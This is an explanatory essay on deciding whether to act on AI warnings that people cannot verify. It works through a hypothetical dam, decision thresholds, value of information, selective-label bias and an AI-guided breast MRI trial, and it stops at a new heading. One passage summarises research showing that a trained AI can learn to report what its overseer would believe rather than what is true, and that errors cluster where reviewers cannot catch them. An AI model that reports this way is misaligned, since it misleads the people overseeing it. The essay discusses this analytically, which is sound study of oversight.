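# Deciding whether to act on AI warnings that humans cannot independently verify

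## Why some AI warnings cannot be checked

An AI warning is a claim by an AI system that a harm exists or is coming, meant to prompt action. Many are easy to check. If software reports a fire in a server room, someone can go and look. Other warnings are difficult or impossible to check, and the people responsible have to decide what to do without knowing whether the warning is true.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system monitors a large dam through thousands of sensors for pressure, seepage and movement. It reports a flaw deep in the foundation that could make the dam collapse. The engineers go through the same data and find nothing unusual. They could find out whether the flaw exists only by drilling into the foundation, which is slow and expensive and could weaken the spot in question. The system has been right about blocked drains and a faulty gate, but nobody has tested it on a flaw of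 this kind.

The decision-maker here is the dam's operator, who has four options. Acting means treating the warning as true by emptying the reservoir and moving people out of the valley. Testing first means drilling, then basing the decision on the result. Waiting means running the dam as before while watching for further signs. Ignoring the warning means closing the matter. At first, waiting and ignoring look the same from outside, but an operator who waits intends to look again and has some idea of what would change the decision.

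### What stands in the way of a check

Sometimes people cannot check an AI warning because they cannot see the evidence for it, even when they have the same image as the AI. Researchers at Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, built a model called REDMOD that looks for early pancreatic cancer in the fine texture of tissue on CT scans. They ran it on scans of 219 patients in whom radiologists had found no disease but who were later diagnosed with the cancer. REDMOD flagged 73% of them and radiologists flagged 39%, according to BMJ Group's *Offers potential to shift diagnosis to early stage, treatable disease, say researchers*. A radiologist who doubts one of these flags cannot confirm or rule it out by examining the scan more closely. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* notes that software can also identify a patient's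 sex from a photograph of the retina, a task at which eye doctors do no better than chance.

In other cases people could read the evidence, but someone is keeping it secret. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret the methods their models had used to find weaknesses in internet cryptography.

A warning about the future cannot be checked against the outcome until the outcome is known. This also applies to REDMOD's flags, which came an average of 475 days before diagnosis. The comparison group consisted of patients who had still not developed the cancer up to three years later.

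Sometimes a test exists but costs too much, takes too long or does harm. Doctors can confirm a sudden blockage in the heart's arteries by threading a catheter into them, but they will not do that to every patient who arrives with chest pain.

Acting on a warning can also make it impossible to find out whether the warning was true. If an operator empties a reservoir because of a warning that the dam will fail, nobody learns whether the dam would have held when full. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. Nobody knows whether 1,429 of them would have recovered, because doctors withdrew or limited life support, or because something else, such as organ failure, intervened. Earlier prediction models often counted such patients as people who could not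 have recovered, so the models largely learned to predict when doctors give up. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses the same problem in courts, where a judge who detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have committed another crime.

Whether a warning can be checked also depends on who is checking it and when. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a fact latent for a person who cannot observe it directly. They give the example of Neptune. Astronomers had worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet must exist and roughly where it was. Its existence remained latent for them until September 1846, when Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the predicted position and found the planet about one degree away. The dam's operator can likewise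 check the warning directly by drilling.

### Counting true and false warnings

When nobody can check a particular warning, it still helps to know how often warnings of that kind are true. People who develop diabetes after the age of 50 have a raised risk of pancreatic cancer. *Metabolic Syndrome and Pancreatic Cancer* reports that about 0.8 to 1.0% of them are diagnosed with the cancer within three years, or about 8 to 10 in every 1,000. This is the base rate, or how often the danger is present before any warning.

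Now suppose REDMOD reads a scan of each of the 1,000 people. Its sensitivity, the share of real dangers on which it warns, is 73%, so it flags about 7 of the 10 with cancer. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026) reports that the model correctly cleared 81% of the healthy patients from several hospitals. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless situations on which it warns, is therefore 19%, so it also flags about 188 of the 990 people without cancer. Of the about 195 people flagged, 7 have the disease. The positive predictive value, the share of warnings that turn out to be true, is a little under 4%.

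This estimate is rough because it combines a base rate from one group of patients with error rates from others. On a second set of scans, REDMOD cleared 87.5% of healthy patients, which would raise the predictive value to between 5 and 6%. Mayo Clinic is running a trial in people at raised risk, many of them newly diabetic, that should measure the predictive value directly. The broad result would hold even if the inputs were well off. Although the model beats expert radiologists, most of its warnings would be wrong because healthy people outnumber sick people by 99 to 1.

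The base rate can matter more than the quality of the test. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites an example from Germany's public health institute about a rapid Covid-19 test with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. If 100 people in 1,000 are infected, the test finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 18 others, so about 82% of positive results are true. If only 5 people in 10,000 are infected, the same test finds 4 of them and wrongly flags 200 others, so only about 2% of positive results are true.

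People, including experts, often misjudge a test's predictive value, usually by confusing it with the test's sensitivity. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* gives a textbook case in which a mammogram detects 90% of breast cancers. Many would conclude that a woman with a positive result has a 90% chance of cancer. With a base rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, her chance is about 9%, because out of 1,000 women, 9 with cancer test positive and so do 89 without it. Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight such problems, stated in percentages. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of participants answered wrongly, often with confidence, and the physicians did not do significantly better than the students. People do better when the problems use numbers of people instead of percentages. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex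 inference tasks* describes an older experiment in which the share of 160 gynecologists who answered correctly rose from 21% to 87% when the researchers made this change.

Some systems attach a probability to each warning. Such a system is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among 1,000 situations to which it gives a 20% chance of danger, about 200 should prove dangerous. Calibration differs from the ability to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones. A system that gave every sound dam an 80% chance of failure and every failing dam a 90% chance would rank every failing dam above every sound one, but an operator who trusted the 80% figure would empty reservoirs unnecessarily.

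Measuring calibration requires known outcomes. Shen and colleagues point out that ordinary calibration is therefore undefined for patients whose recovery nobody could observe, and these are the patients for whom doctors most need a trustworthy probability. In place of outcomes, they used estimates from three to five experts per patient of how likely recovery would have been. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well could still give substantially different probabilities for the others. Comparing the models with the experts' estimates reveals this disagreement but cannot establish which model is right, because the estimates are also guesses.

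### The claim, the source and the damage

An operator that cannot or will not drill to check the claim can still check its source by looking at the system's record and the interests behind it. United Nations University lists sensible questions for anyone relying on AI in a consequential decision: what data the system was trained on, what objectives shaped it, where it fails, whether anyone has tested it independently, and whether the present situation differs from those it has handled before. Interests belong on the list too, because a firm that would be blamed for a missed flaw has reason to set its system to warn early, while a firm whose customers complain about false alarms has reason to do the opposite.

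A decision-maker can also limit the damage in case the warning is wrong, or is right but not believed. The operator might lower the water by a few metres and rehearse the evacuation without ordering it. Mayo Clinic's researchers have a similar step in mind for REDMOD, where a flag could lead to a more specialised scan. Nobody has to know whether the warning is true to take such steps, but the steps must be small enough to be acceptable even for a false alarm.

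Checking the source mostly means checking its record, which consists of cases where someone found out the answer. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that the common advice to trust an AI exactly as much as it deserves assumes someone can judge whether its outputs are correct. The dam's engineers could do that for the blocked drains, but they have difficulty knowing what those results show about the foundation.

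### Whether a good record carries over

An AI model that does well on the cases people check may do worse on the rest, partly because people choose which cases to check. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three AI models to predict from electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, which patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. They trained the models only on patients whom doctors had sent for a catheter test. They scored each model by how often it would rank a patient with a bad outcome above one without, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients but only 0.38 to 0.48, worse than chance, among patients who had not had the test.

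An example with invented numbers shows how a model can rate lower-risk patients as higher risk. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal-looking tracings, and 100 of them are ill in a way that the tracing cannot show. Doctors test 80 of those 100 because they notice symptoms, and they also test 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Another 1,000 patients have abnormal tracings, and 400 of them are ill. Doctors test 90% of this group, regardless of symptoms.

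| Tracing | Ill among the tested | Ill among the untested |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 of 170 (47%) | 20 of 830 (2%) |
| Abnormal | 360 of 900 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

A model trained only on tracings from tested patients will learn that a normal tracing signals more danger than an abnormal one. This is true of the tested patients, the only ones whose results anyone can check, because doctors tested people with normal tracings when their symptoms were worrying. The model never saw those symptoms, so it wrongly applies the same pattern to untested patients, among whom an abnormal tracing signals more danger.

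Nobody had examined the untested patients' arteries, so the real study instead measured whether they suffered a major cardiac event within 30 days. That change of measure may explain some of the drop, but it can hardly explain all of it. Models trained only on the kinds of heart attack that show on a tracing kept scores of 0.68 to 0.71, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the tracing normal, fell to 0.31. A record is therefore more likely to carry over when the system's data contain real traces of the danger. For the dam, it is worth asking whether a flaw in the foundation would move the sensors at all. It also matters how the earlier warnings were confirmed. If engineers followed them up only where they had already noticed damp concrete, the record shows how reliable the warnings are when combined with that sign, not on their own.

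Training can create a second gap. Friedl and colleagues consider an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer marking its answers. Even if every mark is right, the AI can earn full marks either by reporting what is true of the code or by reporting what the engineer would conclude. The two answers differ only on code too subtle for the engineer to judge, and that code is never marked. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method cannot guarantee honest reporting if it relies on behaviour alone and has no preference among equally capable systems. If the engineer's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, a fully capable system is certain to learn to report what the engineer would conclude. If the marks are perfect, the theorem shows only that this could happen. It does not rule out a guarantee from methods that look inside the model.

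This failure would not explain the alarm at the dam, because a system that had learned to reproduce the engineers' opinion would have found nothing, as they did. But the engineers should put less trust in the absence of warnings about other flaws.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry about using AI agents in safety research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. A long run of approved work is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes how users of a mostly reliable system also gradually stop checking it, and so miss the errors that are left.

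Nobody can directly measure how well an AI's record carries over to cases that nobody can evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues propose approximating this with problems whose answers exist but are out of reach of the people being tested, such as questions that a specialist can settle and a layperson cannot, or research finished after the AI's training data ended. The test of REDMOD on old scans was roughly of this kind, since the radiologists had seen nothing on the scans and the answer emerged later. The dam's operator could ask for a similar test using sensor data recorded at other dams before anyone drilled, with the drilling results withheld until the system has produced its assessment. That would provide a far better record than one about drains, although it would still cover only dams that somebody once had a reason to drill.

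## Calculating whether to act, test or wait

Suppose the dam's operator runs the trial on old data from other dams and gets usable error rates. The system warns of 80% of foundation flaws and raises a false alarm at 4% of sound dams. About 1% of dams like this one have such a flaw. A flawed dam will fail unless someone acts, and a failure costs $1 billion, including a sum for the lives lost. Emptying the reservoir costs $50 million and prevents the whole loss. These figures are invented and tidier than real ones would be, but they allow a full calculation.

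Among 100,000 such dams, the system would give 800 true warnings and 3,960 false ones, so 16.8% of its warnings would be true. The likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, gives the same result with less arithmetic. Here the ratio is 20, so a warning multiplies the odds of a flaw by 20. The odds rise from 1 to 99 before the warning to 20 to 99 after it, which is a probability of 16.8%.

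### The action threshold

An operator who cannot drill must either empty the reservoir or leave it full. If the probability of a flaw is p, leaving it full costs 1,000 × p on average, while emptying it costs 50 whether or not there is a flaw. The two are equal when p is 50/1,000, or 5%. This action threshold is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting averts. At 16.8%, leaving the reservoir full would cost 168 on average, so the operator should empty it, even though about five in six such warnings are false.

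Doctors can use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient when no further test is available. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, derive the threshold as H/(H + B), where H is the harm of treating a healthy patient and B is the benefit of treating a sick one. For the dam, H is the 50 wasted on a sound dam and B is the 950 saved on a flawed one, so the threshold is again 5%. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, write the formula as 1/(1 + B/H), which shows that only the ratio of benefit to harm matters. A benefit 19 times the harm gives a threshold of 5%.

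In practice, people often demand far more certainty than this. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed five studies of tuberculosis and found that most doctors would not treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20 to 50%. The threshold calculated from the harms of the disease and the treatment was around 2 to 3%. The doctors' estimates of the individual risks were close to those in the literature, so the gap seems to arise when they combine the risks into a decision. One likely reason is that doctors consider harm they cause by treating worse than harm they allow by not treating. If they hold that view on reflection, the formula should include it. But in a group of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, including regret and cost raised the calculated threshold only from 2.8% to 11.9%, while their intuitive threshold was 52.5%. The dam's operator may feel a similar reluctance to act, since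 everyone would see a reservoir emptied unnecessarily.

The threshold also depends on how urgent the case is. A South African study in the same review inferred thresholds from doctors' choices about imaginary patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The threshold was 3.4% for an unstable hospital patient and 79.6% for a stable one.

The formula assumes that the probability of danger and the size of the loss are independent. *The threshold model revisited* also considers the case where they are not. For instance, a large flaw might be both easier for the sensors to detect and more destructive. The flaws that trigger true warnings would then cause a higher average loss than flaws in general, so the operator should act at a lower probability of danger.

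### What drilling is worth

Suppose the operator can drill into the foundation at a cost of 5, and drilling gives the right result 90% of the time, whether or not there is a flaw. After a warning, drilling will indicate a flaw in 23.4% of cases, correctly in 15.1% and wrongly in 8.3%. The operator empties the reservoir in those cases and otherwise leaves it full. Averaged over all warnings, emptying it costs 11.7, and failures from the 1.7% of cases where drilling misses a flaw cost 16.8. The total is 28.5, compared with 50 for emptying the reservoir at once. Drilling therefore saves 21.5 before its own cost and 16.5 after it.

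The 21.5 is the expected value of sample information, which is how much an imperfect test improves the expected outcome of the decision. For a test that is never wrong, the equivalent is the expected value of perfect information. With a perfect test, the operator would empty the reservoir only in the 16.8% of cases with a flaw, at an average cost of 8.4, so the test would be worth 41.6. No study of the foundation can be worth more than that, so the operator can reject any that costs more, however accurate it is. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* attributes this measure to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, and notes that ecologists have used it to find when to stop monitoring and start acting.

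In 1961, Raiffa and Schlaifer defined the value of information as the gain in expected utility, where utility measures how good or bad an outcome is. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that Ronald Howard, later in the 1960s, defined it as the most one should pay for the information. The two definitions give the same number for an operator who cares only about average cost, but they can differ for one who would pay extra to avoid a disaster.

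Information has no value if it cannot change the decision. Suppose that another month of sensor readings would be right only 70% of the time. Reassuring readings would lower the probability of a flaw from 16.8% to 8%, which is still above the action threshold. The operator would empty the reservoir whatever the readings showed, so they would be worth nothing even if they were free and immediate.

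### The two testing thresholds

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when a test is worth doing. If the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test and follow the result.

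The dam's thresholds come from comparing the average cost of drilling first with the costs of the other two options. The operator pays 5 for the drilling, 50 × 0.9p for emptying the reservoir when drilling finds a real flaw, 50 × 0.1(1 − p) for emptying it when drilling indicates a flaw that does not exist, and 1,000 × 0.1p for flaws that drilling misses. These add up to 10 + 140p. Doing nothing costs 1,000p, which equals that sum when p is 10/860, or 1.2%. Emptying at once costs 50, which equals it when p is 40/140, or 28.6%. Drilling first is cheapest when p is between those two values.

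| Probability of a flaw | Do nothing | Drill first | Empty at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (system gives no warning) | 2.1 | 10.3 | 50 |
| 1% (base rate) | 10 | 11.4 | 50 |
| 5% (action threshold) | 50 | 17 | 50 |
| 16.8% (after the warning) | 168 | 33.5 | 50 |
| 40% | 400 | 66 | 50 |

Drilling saves the most when the probability of a flaw is 5%, the point at which an operator without a drill would have no reason to prefer either course. At 40%, it is still very uncertain whether the flaw exists, but drilling would waste money because even a reassuring result would leave a 6.9% probability of a flaw, and the operator would still have to empty the reservoir.

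De Rooij and colleagues use a version of these formulas that leaves out the cost of the test, which would widen the dam's range to between 0.6% and 32.1%. They warn that this simpler version can mislead when a test is expensive or harmful, especially for patients just above the lower threshold. Tsalatsanis and colleagues include the test's harm, using the example of a prostate biopsy, which may cause bleeding or infection. They also model doctors who decide partly by how much they would regret each mistake. A doctor guided by regret alone would never order a test, because they would not consider the probability of disease.

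### Free evidence, and the cost of waiting for it

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains the proof and its forerunners, including an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The dam example illustrates the proof. The table divides the average cost of each action after the warning according to what drilling would indicate, excluding the cost of drilling.

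| | Drilling indicates a flaw | Drilling indicates sound rock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the reservoir | 11.7 | 38.3 | 50 |
| Leave it full | 151.3 | 16.8 | 168.1 |

Without the result, the operator has to choose a single row, and the lower total is 50. With the result, the operator can choose the smaller number in each column, for a total of 28.5. Choosing by column can never give a higher total than choosing a single row, because the operator can still choose the same row every time. Good's proof generalizes this argument to any number of actions and results. Evidence strictly improves the expected outcome unless one action is best whatever the result, as with the sensor readings that were right 70% of the time. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves extended the proof to evidence that is itself uncertain.

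The proof assumes that collecting the evidence costs nothing and does not affect what the decision-maker is trying to find out. Drilling, however, costs 5 and could weaken the foundation. If the borehole had about a 2% chance of making a sound dam collapse, the expected damage would cancel the whole gain of 16.5.

Delay can cost even more, because a flawed dam might fail before the drilling is finished. If the operator drills, a flawed dam costs 145 on average in emptying and missed flaws, so a failure during the drilling adds the other 855 of the 1,000. Since 16.8% of the dams with warnings are flawed, each percentage point of risk that a flawed dam fails during the drilling adds about 1.4 to the average cost. Drilling's advantage of 16.5 disappears when that risk reaches about 11%, and above that the operator should empty the reservoir at once. Even a perfect test at the same price would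 stop being worthwhile at about 23%. An operator deciding whether to drill therefore needs to know how soon the dam could fail, and a warning may not include that.

For the same reason, a quick, rough test can be worth more than a slow, accurate one. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, compared two hypothetical tests of a potentially deadly chemical for a population of 350 million. One took a year and cost $5,000. The other took five years and cost $5 million, but left much less uncertainty. They assumed that the regulator restricts a chemical only when it is confident that the risk exceeds a fixed limit. When the regulator knew very little about the chemical at the start, the slow test would have been worth $36.7 billion and the quick one $31.4 billion if both results had been available immediately.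 After subtracting the cost of delay, the slow test was worth $23.1 billion and the quick one $28.9 billion. When the regulator already had some information about how toxic the chemical was, the slow test was worth more despite the delay, although the quick one still gave a far better return per dollar.

*EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency compared a faster type of health assessment with traditional toxicity testing. EPA (2023) reports that the faster assessment was most often the better choice under the assumptions considered. The agency was evaluating its own product, so the result deserves some caution.

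### Keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that it can be worth putting off an irreversible choice if more information is on the way. Their example was developing wild land. If the owner leaves a valley wild this year, a developer can still build there next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness after building on it. Development should therefore meet a higher standard than a simple comparison of average benefits, even for someone who does not mind risk.

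At the dam, this argument can support either drilling or emptying the reservoir first. The operator cannot recover money spent on emptying the reservoir, which is a reason to drill first. But nobody can undo a collapse, which is a reason to empty the reservoir, drill while it is empty, and refill it if the rock seems sound. The choice depends on how much of the cost of emptying the reservoir the operator can still avoid by reversing the decision.

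Suppose that draining the reservoir and doing without it during the drilling costs 10 of the 50, and leaving it empty for years afterwards costs the other 40. Suppose also that one flawed dam in five would fail during the drilling if the reservoir were full. Draining it permanently costs 50, and drilling with it full costs 62.3 on average. Draining it, drilling, and refilling it if the result is reassuring costs 41.2 on average. This total includes 10 for the draining, 5 for the drilling, 9.4 for the cases in which the reservoir stays empty, and 16.8 for expected losses from flaws that drilling misses.

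Lowering the water partway can also help. If lowering it by a few metres costs 4 and cuts the risk of failure during the drilling from 20% to 5%, then lowering it and drilling costs 44.7 on average. That is slightly more than the cost of emptying the reservoir and refilling it, but less than the cost of emptying it for good, so partial lowering would be the best choice if refilling were impractical.

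The cost of small precautions adds up when warnings are frequent. An agency responsible for 1,000 such dams would get about 48 warnings, 40 of them false, and lowering the water every time would cost about 190. Postponing the decision adds risk, so it is worthwhile only if the operator will use the time to learn more by drilling, watching the dam or testing the warning system.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

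No real operator would have such precise numbers. Foundation failures are rare and every dam is different, so the base rate is partly a guess. The error rates come from dams that someone had a reason to drill, which may not be typical. The chance of a collapse in the next few weeks may be little more than an engineer's hunch. A calculation to one decimal place can make these guesses look far more reliable than they are.

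Because some of the numbers are guesses, the operator can vary them to see whether the decision changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. If there is no risk of failure during the drilling, drilling remains the best choice for any base rate from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 50, or any false-alarm rate from about 2% to 69%, with the other numbers unchanged. The operator can therefore be badly wrong about either and still make the right decision. The time to failure matters much more, because a difference of a few weeks could move the risk of failure during drilling across the 11% threshold and change the decision.

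Analysts can also calculate the value of knowing one of the uncertain numbers. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls this the expected value of partial perfect information, and *Value of Information* treats such calculations as a form of sensitivity analysis. They show how much knowing the number could improve the decision, while ordinary sensitivity analysis shows how far the result moves when an input changes.

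Suppose the system's false-alarm rate is either 1% or 7%, and the operator considered the two rates equally likely before the warning. If it is 1%, the warning implies a 44.7% chance of a flaw, and the operator should empty the reservoir at once. If it is 7%, the chance is 10.3%, and the operator should drill. Finding out which rate is correct would reduce the average cost from 33.5 to 29.3. A better trial of the warning system would therefore be worth up to 4.2, provided the results arrive in time.

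Another reply is to use ranges instead of single numbers. If the engineers agree only that the base rate is between 0.1% and 1.6%, the probability of a flaw after the warning is between about 2% and 25%. If they couldn't drill, this range wouldn't settle what to do, because leaving the reservoir full is better at 2% and emptying it is better at 25%. But drilling is better than both throughout the range, so they can agree to drill without agreeing on the base rate. If the range extended beyond one of the testing thresholds, no single option would be best throughout it, and the engineers would need another rule for choosing.

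Ranges also have a theoretical drawback. Bradley and Steele (2015) show in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that Good's result does not hold for people whose probabilities are ranges, under the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. One difficulty is that new evidence can widen a range, so someone may have a clear decision before an observation but not after it.

The operator can decide even without estimating the probability that the dam is flawed. Under the minimax regret rule, an option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best choice in hindsight, and the operator picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Emptying the reservoir has a worst-case regret of 50, the amount wasted if the dam is sound. Leaving it full has a worst-case regret of 950, which occurs if the dam is flawed. Drilling first is also worst if the dam is flawed, with an average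 regret of 100, because drilling costs 5 and misses one flaw in ten. Emptying the reservoir at once is therefore the best option under this rule. Drilling would be better only if it caught more than about 95% of flaws.

This rule is a poor guide to AI warnings. The regrets would still be 50 and 950 even if the warning had one chance in a million of being true, so the operator would have to empty the reservoir after every warning, however unreliable the system. Whoever describes the possible loss could also control the decision by exaggerating it. Sensitivity analysis and ranges are more useful, since the operator usually knows at least roughly how likely the danger is.

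### When people have to pay to check an AI

The calculations so far assume that the operator checks the warning whenever checking is worthwhile. Three theoretical papers from 2026 examine how people's willingness to check changes as AI output becomes more common or more informative.

*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who can ignore a research paper, spend resources checking it, or trust it without checking. They decide by the author's reputation, defined as the probability that the paper is correct. Readers ignore papers below one cut-off, trust those above another, and check those in between. These cut-offs are the testing thresholds for a test that is never wrong. With the dam's numbers, a perfect drill costing 5 would be worth using at probabilities between 0.5% and 90%. A higher price would narrow this range from both ends, and at a price of 47.5 only the action threshold,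 5%, would remain.

In Kuhle's model, AI makes papers easier to write while readers' attention stays fixed, so checking one paper leaves less attention for the growing number of others. As the effort of writing falls to zero, the share of papers that readers check also approaches zero, and they judge the rest by reputation alone. If AI warnings multiply faster than people's capacity to check them, the same reasoning suggests that decision-makers will rely increasingly on the system's reputation. The trend reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing.

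People may also check too little because they do not suffer all the harm from a mistake. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model employees who choose whether to give a task to an AI and how much effort to put into checking its work. The employer judges only the results and may lose more from an error than the employee does. An employee who is bad at finding errors may then reasonably hand over the task and stop checking, which leaves the employer worse off than before it introduced the AI. A small difference in checking ability can determine whether an employee accepts the AI's work unchecked, or instead checks it or does the task by hand.

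A simple version of this problem could arise at the dam. Suppose the engineer who decides pays the full 5 for drilling out of a departmental budget but bears only a tenth of the other costs. Emptying the reservoir then costs the engineer 5, while drilling first costs at least 5.5. The engineer will never drill, and will empty the reservoir whenever the probability of a flaw is above 5%. For the operator as a whole, drilling would still be better over most of the range from 1.2% to 28.6%.

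Accurate advice can also lead to worse decisions by making further checks seem unnecessary. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which a patient has a 30% chance of a mild condition, a 10% chance of a severe one, and a 60% chance of one that treatment makes worse. Treatment has a value of 1 for patients with the mild condition, 3 for those with the severe one, and −3 for the rest. Without AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run tests before deciding. The resulting decisions are worth an average of 0.364 per patient, or 0.120 after subtracting the 0.244 cost of testing.

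Now an AI tells the doctor, without error, whether the patient's condition is severe. The doctor treats the severe patients, which is worth 0.300 on average. Among the others, treatment would harm two patients for every mild one it would help, and further tests no longer seem worthwhile. The doctor therefore stops testing and treats none of them, so the mild patients miss out on treatment. The value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300.

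Whether this counts as harm depends on who pays for the tests. The net value has risen from 0.120 to 0.300 because the doctor has saved more on testing than the patients have lost. If the patients paid for the tests, they would be better off overall. If the doctor saves time while the patients lose health, the AI has helped the doctor and harmed the patients. Chen and colleagues also give an example with a different way of pricing information, in which AI advice lowers the net value as well.

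One proof shows that, when there are only two possible states, such as a flawed dam and a sound one, advice cannot make decisions worse on average by discouraging people from investigating. But the proof assumes that people can buy as much or as little information as they like, at a price that depends on how much uncertainty it removes. The dam's operator can only buy one kind of drilling at a fixed price. Suppose that the probability of a flaw is 28%, so that drilling is just worthwhile, and that a further hint from the AI is equally likely to lower it to 27% or raise it to 29%. At 29% the operator stops drilling and empties the reservoir. Excluding the cost of drilling, the hint raises the average loss from 44.2 to 46.4. Real dams can also have more than two states, since a warning might come from a dangerous flaw, a harmless crack or a faulty sensor, and each calls for a different response.

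Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations using AI advice record follow-up tests and reviews as well as final decisions. If the dam's engineers drill less often after the system arrives, these records should show whether the warnings have made drilling unnecessary or have only discouraged it.

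## AI scores that send patients with normal results for further tests

The numbers in the dam example were invented, but trials in breast screening and heart disease provide real ones for the same kind of decision. In these trials, an AI warning led to a better test before anyone treated the patient. The patients had already had an ordinary test, and their doctors could not see the disease in the results.

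### How a Swedish hospital chose women for MRI

Mammograms miss many cancers. Around 30% of the cancers in women who attend screening are interval cancers, which cause symptoms between a clear mammogram and the next scheduled one. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is more sensitive, but the machines are expensive and trained staff are scarce, so screening programmes cannot offer it to everyone.

*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm that used an AI score to decide who should be offered a supplemental MRI. The software, AISmartDensity, averages the scores of three models and adjusts for age. The first model estimates a healthy woman's risk of developing breast cancer within five years. The second estimates how easily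 her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and was trained on radiologists' rankings of how hard normal mammograms were to read. The third looks for signs of cancer already present.

A radiologist cannot confirm such a score by going back to the mammogram. The hospital's radiologists had already read each image twice and cleared it, and a high score for future risk or hidden tumours does not depend on anything suspicious being visible. A radiologist might agree with the model for cancer signs on a second look, and Salim and colleagues did notice faint suspicious features in some of the mammograms once they knew the women had cancer. But for 16 of the 36 cancers that the trial's scans found, the score for risk or for hidden tumours was higher than the score for visible signs.

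The researchers ran the software on the clear mammograms of 59,354 women, leaving out those who already received extra scans because of their genes or family history. It scored 4,103 of them (6.9%) above the cut-off. About a third of the women invited to take part agreed, 1,315 in total. The researchers offered an MRI to 663 of them, chosen at random, and left the other 652 in ordinary screening. Of the women offered an MRI, 559 had one.

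### What the scans found

The scans led to 36 cancer diagnoses, or 64.4 for every 1,000 women scanned. No one had surgery based on the AI score or the MRI alone, and each result justified only the next test.

| Stage | Women | Share with confirmed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| High AI score, then MRI | 559 | 6.4% |
| Suspicious finding on the MRI | 95 | 37.9% |
| Biopsy | 71 | 50.7% |

About as many women had a biopsy that found no cancer as had one that found cancer. Another 24 women had a finding that doctors could not locate well enough to biopsy, so the trial offered them repeat scans over two years. In all, 59 of the 523 women without a cancer diagnosis, or 11%, had a false or unresolved alarm from the MRI.

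In the Stockholm trial, 12.7% of the women had a biopsy, which is high for a screening test. *Dense breasts and women's health* cites a meta-analysis in which MRI screening raised the share from 3% to 6%. The Stockholm women were more likely to have cancer, and Swedish doctors commonly take samples from lesions that look "probably benign". In this trial, 13% of those lesions were cancer.

Women are usually chosen for extra scans by breast density, because dense tissue hides tumours and is associated with a higher risk of them. The Dutch DENSE trial offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts and found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans, about a quarter of the Stockholm rate. Strand (2026), in *Forskningsrapport*, a report to a charity that helped fund the Swedish work, gives the difference as one cancer for every 15 women scanned instead of one for every 60.

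This compares two trials from different countries, and the Dutch women were all at least 50, while the Swedish programme starts at 40. Density and the AI score also pick out largely different women. Only 12% of the Stockholm women with extremely dense breasts scored above the cut-off. The trial did not offer scans to the other 4,833, so nobody knows how many cancers a density rule would have found in Stockholm. If the Dutch rate had held, scanning all 5,515 women with extremely dense breasts would have found about 91 cancers, against about 264 from scanning all 4,103 women with high AI scores. The AI score would still have found more cancers even if the estimate of 91 were much too low.

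### Late cancers after 27 months

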